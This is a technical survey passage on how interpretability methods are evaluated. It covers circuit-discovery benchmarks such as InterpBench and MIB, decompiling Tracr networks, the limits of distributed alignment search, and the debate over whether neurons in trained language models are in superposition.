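On a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues left the reason to future work. ACDC usually found circuits more easily in compiled networks than in trained ones, scoring at least as high on the compiled version for all but five programs.

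### What small gradients do to a method

Subnetwork probing and plain EAP did worse than ACDC, which uses no gradients. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because training the models to 100% on both intervention accuracies left them with very small gradients.

Training a network until it is always right shrinks its gradients. With cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct label's score is *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of that label, so the gradient is −0.1 at *p* = 0.9 and −0.001 at *p* = 0.999. But shrinking every edge's gradient by the same factor would not change the ranking of the edges or the area under the curve, so the damage must come from uneven shrinking. In the two-head example, the gradient is zero for both true edges, so any false edge with a small nonzero score ranks above them.

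The success of EAP-IG fits this explanation. EAP-IG uses the same kind of gradient as plain EAP but also measures it away from the normal input, where the network is less certain and its output is less flat. Subnetwork probing also takes gradients at blended values, which may be why its edge-level version did nearly as well.

Dividing by the size of the gradient helps other gradient-based methods only if the whole gradient has shrunk equally. NPEFF normalises its Fisher matrices, so a uniformly small gradient would not affect its results. But NPEFF would still miss a connection whose gradient is close to zero on the test inputs. A low score for a gradient-based method on InterpBench could therefore be due to how the benchmark's models were trained as much as to the method.

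Gupta and colleagues did not test their explanation. One test would be to stop training at several levels of intervention accuracy and run EAP on each resulting network. If they are right, EAP should do better on the less thoroughly trained networks, as long as the circuit is still correct.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) compares methods on both a known circuit and language models in the same table. The known circuit is the simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), in a single semi-synthetic network. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, tested on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

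Nobody knows the true circuits in the language models, so there the benchmark scores how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Let *m* be the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the corrupted input. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where ∅ is the network with every edge corrupted. A method supplies circuits $C_k$ that keep a share *k* of the edges, and the benchmark combines them into two scores:

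$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the whole model. CMD is 0 for circuits that match the model exactly.

| Method | Known circuit, area under ROC curve | GPT-2 on IOI, CMD | Qwen on IOI, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
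| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, values replaced by means | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned edge mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Higher is better in the first column of scores and lower is better in the other two.

Plain EAP does much better here than on the 16 InterpBench models, and slightly beats one version of EAP-IG. So training a network on interchange interventions does not always make plain gradients unreliable, though this is only one network. The random scores averaged 0.44 over three runs instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

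Exact patching measures the effect that EAP only estimates, yet it ranks a random true edge above a random false one only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. *MIB* suggests that this is because exact patching is so slow that it ran on fewer examples, and because testing edges one at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Ranking edges by signed effect could also produce a score this low, because edges with strong negative effects would come last.

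The table includes eight of the eleven rows that have scores in all three columns. Across the ten methods other than random scores, the rank correlation between success on the known circuit and success on GPT-2 is about zero. For Qwen, on the same task, it is about 0.65. A method's rank on the known circuit therefore helps predict its rank on Qwen but is almost no help for GPT-2, where exact patching moves from last place to first.

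Some of this disagreement comes from the scoring rather than the networks. EAP with mean values is second best at finding the known edges but far behind ordinary EAP on GPT-2. The benchmark tests circuits by inserting corrupted values, which favours methods that also use corrupted values to find circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this research, notes that changing how one replaces values can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. Computing CMD on the known circuit too could show how much the scoring matters.

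Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness also misranked circuits of the same size from a single discovery method, run with 30 random seeds per task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points to another source of inflated scores. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, including ones the discovery method never identified.

*MIB* has a second track, on finding where a model stores a variable. The variables come from hypothesised programs, such as one that carries the one in addition, and methods are scored by interchange intervention accuracy. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions using the program's variable as a training signal. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. For example, when the variable was the position of the correct answer in science questions, the average accuracies in Gemma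 2 were 76% for the learned directions, 63% for neurons and 54% for autoencoder features.

### Newer methods

Most recent improvements to circuit discovery have not been scored on a known circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight new approaches to the circuit track of *MIB*. One averages three versions of attribution patching with a learned mask, and scored a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's IOI task, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another resamples the data and drops edges whose estimated effect keeps changing sign. The known-circuit column of the results table is blank for all the new entries.

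*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which accounts for interactions between components, and tests it on twelve combinations of model and task from the same benchmark. Its total for 1 − CMD was 9.1, compared with 1.0 for another method, MAttr. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits did the tasks better than the full models. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests its method against hand-mapped circuits in GPT-2, where the method scored higher than ACDC on IOI but lower on comparing years.

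Two papers from 2026 do report results on InterpBench. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, dispense with interventions altogether. Their CircuitLasso runs the network normally, records the activations *X* of all its parts, and predicts the later ones from the earlier ones:

$$\min_A\ \|X-A^TX\|_F^2+\lambda\|A\|_1$$

The penalty sets most entries of *A* to zero, and the remaining entries are the edges. On 16 programs and the IOI model, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP and EAP-IG but much faster.

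This result is useful evidence about speed, but weaker evidence about finding causes. Two heads that read the same token will have correlated activations even if neither reads the other, and Yin and colleagues say their method isn't meant to recover the causal effect of each edge. They also scored accuracy by the number of edges one would have to add or remove to get the true circuit. On circuits as small as InterpBench's, a method that returned no edges could have a fairly low error.

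*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* uses known circuits from 25 model-task pairs to train a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. On 16 other pairs, the network's median area under the ROC curve was 0.946. A second method, fitted separately to each model, reached 0.950. The paper describes both as competitive with ACDC, EAP-IG and the other InterpBench baselines on the same cases, but does not claim that either is the best.

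The argument for using a graph is that edges can interact. If small changes $\Delta m_1$ and $\Delta m_2$ reach the same component along two edges, their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects by about

$$\Delta m_1^{T}\,Q\,\Delta m_2$$

where *Q* is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's input. Methods that score each edge on its own, like EAP, ignore this term. The two heads that can replace each other are an extreme case, since removing either costs nothing and removing both costs everything. But when the researchers stopped the network from passing information between edges, the median fell only to 0.926. Most of the score therefore came from features of the individual edges. Since the training and test networks come from the same procedure, some of those features may be particular to InterpBench.

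### Recovering the whole program

A circuit shows which parts are connected, but a person still has to work out what they compute. Thurnherr and Riesen trained a decompiler on Tracr networks that returns the program itself. Its training set came from about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines. It is a transformer adapted from the design of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser, and it reads each weight matrix as one token and writes the program line by line.

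The decompiler's headline figures, 30% exact copies and more than 70% equivalent programs, come from different tests. In one test, the decompiler was given the correct program up to the current point and only had to predict what came next. In the other, it had to build on its own earlier output, as it would in real use.

| Result on 1,000 new programs | Given the correct program so far | Using its own output |
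|---|---|---|
| Identical to the source | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Same outputs as the source | 41% | 73% |

The fair summary is therefore 26% identical and 73% equivalent.

Comparing the text of the decompiler's output with the source is too strict. In one case, the source took the absolute value of a count, while the decompiler's version replaced negative values with zero. Counts are never negative, so the two lines do the same thing. Different programs can also compile to the same weights, in which case a decompiler can't tell from the weights which program was the source.

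Comparing outputs is too lenient a test of a decompiler, because the decompiler could return a program with the right outputs and the wrong steps, such as one that counts duplicates where the network sorts. Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their programs on 1,000 inputs. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, although only about 5% were exact duplicates.

A tester with a compiler can run a stronger test by compiling the returned program and comparing its weights with the network's. If the weights match, the program correctly describes the network, however it is written. If they differ, the program may still be correct, because a compiler may arrange the same steps in different layers. The tester can then compare the internal variables on the same inputs.

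The rebuilding test that Mehta and colleagues used on networks written by language model agents has the same problem, because a rebuilt network can reach the right answers through different steps. The role labels in AgenticInterpBench instead let a tester check an explanation one component at a time.

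## Working out what a mismatch shows, and whether it carries over to trained networks

A method can miss a true variable for reasons unrelated to its quality. The scoring rule may reject correct answers, the answer key may be wrong for these particular weights, or the data may not contain the variable. A tester should rule these out before blaming the method, because any of them would also make the later checks unreliable.

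### Five checks for a missing variable

1. Was the score at fault? Replace one of the method's components with the variable's own values and score it again. The top-128 rule from the entailment test, for example, would reject even a perfect copy of a variable that is true on only 60 inputs. If a perfect copy fails, the rule has to change.
2. Is the answer key right for these weights? Run an interchange intervention at the place the key gives for the variable. If the output doesn't change as the program predicts, the compiler may have merged the variable into the next step, or training may have changed its encoding. If the network stores the variable twice, the tester has to swap both copies.
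3. Did the method split or merge variables? Try to predict the variable from two or three components together, and test the prediction on new inputs. In the two-variable program, the low-rank Fisher factorisation with three components has no component that correlates with $v_1$ above 0.58. But the component for "only $v_1$" plus the component for "both true" equals $v_1$ exactly, so the method split it. If two or three variables together predict one component, the method merged them.
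4. Could the method's input contain the variable at all? Train an ordinary classifier, using the true labels, on exactly the data the method received. If it does no better than chance on new inputs, the information is probably missing, as it seems to be for the selectors in the entailment test. If it succeeds, the information was there, although a classifier has an easier job because the labels specify what to look for.
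5. Does the method's objective favour another answer? Set the components to the true variables, compute the training loss, and compare it with the loss of the method's own solution. If the true variables have the higher loss, better training won't help. This was the case for feature hedging and for the transcoder that memorised a repeated input. If they have the lower loss, training got stuck, and another random start may work.

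When a component matches none of the program's known variables, the tester can first shuffle the network's weights and rerun the method on the same inputs. If the component reappears, it describes the inputs rather than the computation. If it disappears and no small group of known variables predicts it, it may still correctly describe something that isn't among those variables.

### When many explanations fit

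Small networks can have many correct descriptions. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, the 85 perfect circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total. There were also 159 ways to match an algorithm to neurons, but these used only two of the 56 ways to write XOR with up to three levels of AND and OR gates.

The number of readings is so large partly because XOR has only four possible inputs. If a neuron takes a different value on each of them, there are three places to draw the line between "low" and "high". Six such neurons would allow up to 3<sup>6</sup> = 729 readings. The actual average is about 536 per circuit, because each gate must also follow from the gates before it and many circuits leave out some neurons.

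They then trained networks with two hidden layers of *k* neurons on various logic gates.

| | *k* = 2 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of circuit readings | 38 | 910,000 |
| Median number of ways to match an algorithm to neurons | 8 | 3,700 |

The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way to match an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

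Preferring simpler explanations did not narrow them down to one in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

This is a reason to avoid tiny tasks when testing on known programs. A program with many different inputs and several intermediate steps should leave fewer alternatives, though probably more than one.

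### Maps that do the work themselves

Méloux and colleagues considered only simple readings of neurons. Distributed alignment search allows many more, because it trains an invertible map φ that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. To test whether some of these coordinates hold a variable, it converts the activations for a base and a source input, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, and converts the result back:

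$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_b)\text{ with the chosen coordinates of }\phi(h_s)\big)$$

If the network then gives the answer that the program predicts, the coordinates appear to hold the variable.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that does the task, under a few conditions:

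- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer;
- some setting of each layer's activations can produce every possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps.

XOR, for example, can be written as (*x*₁ OR *x*₂) AND (*x*₁ NAND *x*₂), where NAND is 0 only if both inputs are 1. If the base input is (0, 0) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing the base's OR value with the source's changes OR from 0 to 1. NAND stays at 1, so the program's answer changes from 0 to 1.

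Suppose a network computes XOR without computing OR. Its activations still identify the input, so φ can compute OR from them and store the value in one coordinate. After the swap, φ<sup>−1</sup> can convert the result into any activations that produce a 1, such as those for (0, 1). The network then gives the right answer, even though only φ computes OR.

The experiments show that such maps can also be learned in practice. One network decided whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The algorithm that checks each pair separately fitted the early layers when the maps were linear, but it fitted the third layer much less well. When the maps were flexible and non-linear, it fitted every layer almost perfectly and even reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a network with random weights.

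Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. Only the 160-million and 410-million models had learned the task, but non-linear maps could match the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect on untrained models. The theorem assumes that the network does the task, which the untrained models didn't, so the map presumably supplied that ability as well.

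For an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first vector, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that they found no match because their non-linear map was too small.

### Limiting the maps and testing on new inputs

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance during training, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout. This makes linear maps look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Some networks, including small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, also store information non-linearly.

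Tracr gives each variable in a compiled network its own coordinates, so the tester knows how the variable is encoded. The tester needs no map to find it, or only a rotation if they have rotated the axes. An explanation that needs a more complicated map describes something the compiler did not build. Explanations of semi-synthetic models are harder to judge, because those models' answer keys don't specify how a variable is encoded.

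The choice of map also affects how much a match proves about where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a program and a network can agree under every corresponding intervention without revealing these locations. A stricter definition gives each variable its own non-overlapping block of the network. On a known network, the tester can specify these blocks before running the method.

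Another response is to accept the theorem but require more of an explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if the map between them is complicated. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and then compare the two answers. If she uses a general "same or different" step to do this, she should also be able to tell whether two arrows match once she can tell up from down.

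Sutter and colleagues' results support this test. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with other names. A map that works as a lookup table has no entries for the new names. A compiled network has a fixed vocabulary, so the tester can't add new tokens, but can keep some out of the map's training data.

### Linear maps can also mislead

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe false variables that linear maps can produce. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. No later step uses this neuron, and the model still makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. But a linear map can make it look as if the subject's gender decides between "is" and "are".

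Let the activations be (*g*, *n*), where *g* is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the verb is plural if *n* is positive. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A linear map that uses one coordinate for the variable reads it with a vector *r* and writes it with a vector *w*, where *r* · *w* = 1. A swap gives

$$h'=h_b+\big(r\cdot(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w$$

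With *r* = (1, 0.5) and *w* = (0, 2), swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence changes (−1, −1) to (−1, 3). The verb becomes plural because the map reads the difference in gender and writes it to the coordinate for number.

A rotation must read and write along the same direction, so *w* = *r*. In this example, the best it can do is move the man's activations to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. Rotations are therefore safer than other linear maps, but the paper proves that they can also produce false variables under stricter conditions.

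The researchers found this false link between gender and number in Pythia 1B. They also found a more plausible false variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. *MIB* had proposed that such a model might compute whether to carry a one. If so, copying the value of this variable from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but maps that could also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions found it.

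Two further checks suggested that the carry variable was false. The first was to move the activations to many points in the two dimensions and record the answers. With a real variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural in subject-verb agreement, each input's activations lie in the region that produces its output. The activations for the addition problems differed along one diagonal, but moving them along the other diagonal changed the answers.

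They then deleted the two dimensions. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12 ± 0.13% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. This suggests that the model hardly needs these two dimensions for addition, but the evidence is not conclusive, because accuracy was slightly lower than after the random deletions and language models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

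A compiled network would be a good way to measure how reliable these checks are. In the `frac_prevs` network, no later step reads `tokens:a`. A map that reads it and writes to `is_x` could make it look as if a's count towards the fraction of x's. The tester could then see whether the checks reject that map.

### Comparing explanations without a map

Sun and Toneva avoid choosing a map by comparing networks directly. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

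1. Take networks A and B, and make a variant of A by changing parts that don't belong to its circuit.
2. Measure whether the variant's internal representations are closer to A's or to B's, ignoring differences that a linear transformation can remove.
3. Do the same with a variant of B, and repeat both comparisons many times.

If networks A and B work the same way, a variant should be closer to A about half the time and closer to B the other half, so congruity is near 1. If every variant is closer to the network it came from, congruity is 0.

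On the permutation task, congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On indirect object identification, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

The score could help when a method's components suggest a different program from the author's. The tester could write that program, train several semi-synthetic models on each of the two programs, and use the score to see which group the tested network resembles more. This should distinguish sorting from counting, but closely related programs would be harder to separate, because the score among sorting programs was intermediate.

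### A valid description or an error

An unmatched component may therefore correctly describe a variable that the program's author did not write down. For example, Tracr's sorting network computes 1/(1 + *w*) on the way to the width *w*, but this value appears nowhere in the source code. On the input [3, 1, 2], a component for it has the values 1/3, 1 and 1/2. If the tester changes the value for the token 3 from 1/3 to 1/2, the next layer should recover a width of 1 instead of 2, and the network should assign the 3 to the middle position. If it does, the component describes a variable that the network uses.

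Four experiments help to separate such a component from an error:

| Experiment | Valid description | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the component's value on new inputs | The output changes as predicted | The output changes differently or not at all |
| Delete the component | The network does worse | The network does about as well as before |
| Shuffle the weights and run the method again | The component disappears | The component comes back |
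| Trace the weights | A later step reads what the component describes | No later step reads it |

None of the four tests is enough on its own. The false carry variable passes the swap test but fails the deletion test. A true variable can also fail the deletion test if the network has a second copy of it. Tracing the weights is the most reliable of the four on a compiled network, because the tester can follow every connection.

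The swap test is most useful on inputs where the two descriptions lead to different predictions. For example, two descriptions that add three numbers in different orders lead to different predictions once the tester replaces the intermediate sum.

Two complete explanations might still pass every test. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. A benchmark that accepts only the program author's explanation would count the other as wrong, so it should report such cases separately from errors.

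### What a failure on a small network predicts

The argument for small test networks is that if a method can't find a known mechanism in a simple network, it is unlikely to find an unknown one in a large network. This assumes that the large network is harder in every way that matters to the method. Gupta and colleagues doubt this for Tracr's networks, which contain many zeros and lack superposition. They consider these features a concrete threat to any evaluation that uses Tracr's networks, because researchers can't tune a method's assumptions on such unrealistic networks.

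InterpBench's networks have more realistic weights, which strengthens the argument, but they also have peculiarities. Plain edge attribution patching did badly on the main models, probably because their gradients are small, but it was close to the best method on GPT-2. A method can therefore fail on a small known network and still do well on a larger one.

A failure carries over only if its cause is also present in the larger network, and the five checks can help find that cause. If an autoencoder merges `tokens:x` and `is_x` because they are always on together, the failure is weak evidence about language models, where few features coincide so exactly. If it mixes two features because one often accompanies the other, the same thing probably happens on ordinary text. Chanin and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma 2 2B.

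When the cause of a mismatch is uncertain, the tester can change the suspected feature of the compiled model and keep the program the same. For example, Tracr multiplies its attention scores by 100, which makes the gradients of its selectors practically zero. With a multiplier of 10, the gradient for a head that selects one position would be about $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, and the head would still put more than 99% of its weight on the right position. If NPEFF then recovered the selectors, the compiler's very sharp attention would have caused the failure. If it still missed them, the failure would be more likely to carry over to trained networks.

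The same reasoning applies to the many explanations of small networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not affect large language models, but argue that anyone who thinks it doesn't should show why.

### How much the lack of superposition matters

Sparse autoencoders and several weight decompositions were designed for networks in superposition, which Tracr's networks lack. How much this matters depends on how much superposition trained networks have. In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons in trained networks are much easier to interpret than most of the field had believed.

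Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) examined each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

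The essay also revisits the evidence that first made superposition seem likely. InceptionV1, an early image model, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the original problem came from the architecture and weak tools, not from superposition. Many of the remaining odd combinations have an ordinary explanation. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

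Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on an unrelated prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. In both cases, the neuron helped the model produce "John". Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

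This is stronger evidence than a list of inputs that activate a neuron. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the stream, so a neuron used for two unrelated concepts would normally contribute to both whenever it was active.

But interpretable neurons don't rule out superposition in the residual stream. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point that superposition differs from a neuron responding to several unrelated concepts. A transformer with 32 layers whose MLP blocks are four times as wide as the stream has 32 × 4 = 128 neurons for every dimension of the stream. Even if every neuron responds to exactly one concept, the vectors they write to the stream can't all be at right angles to each other.

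The lack of superposition in compiled networks therefore matters most for methods that work on the residual stream, such as many sparse autoencoders, and less for methods that study individual neurons. For those methods, the new findings make compiled networks look somewhat more realistic than their critics assumed.

A bigger difference may be the number of neurons that take part in each prediction. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In one test, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised a Qwen model's loss by 2.9%.

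inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. This doesn't contradict the claim that each neuron has one job, but it does mean that an explanation of a single prediction has many more parts in a larger model.

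Shone and Dunlap also found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represent related concepts. But in a compiled network, damaging a single dimension can make the answer wrong. A method that removes one part at a time could therefore do well on Tracr's networks and still miss most of the parts that matter in a language model.

The size of a network may affect which components are correct. When Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. A method that returned a component for each kind of car would be correct for the large network but would be splitting a single variable in the small one.
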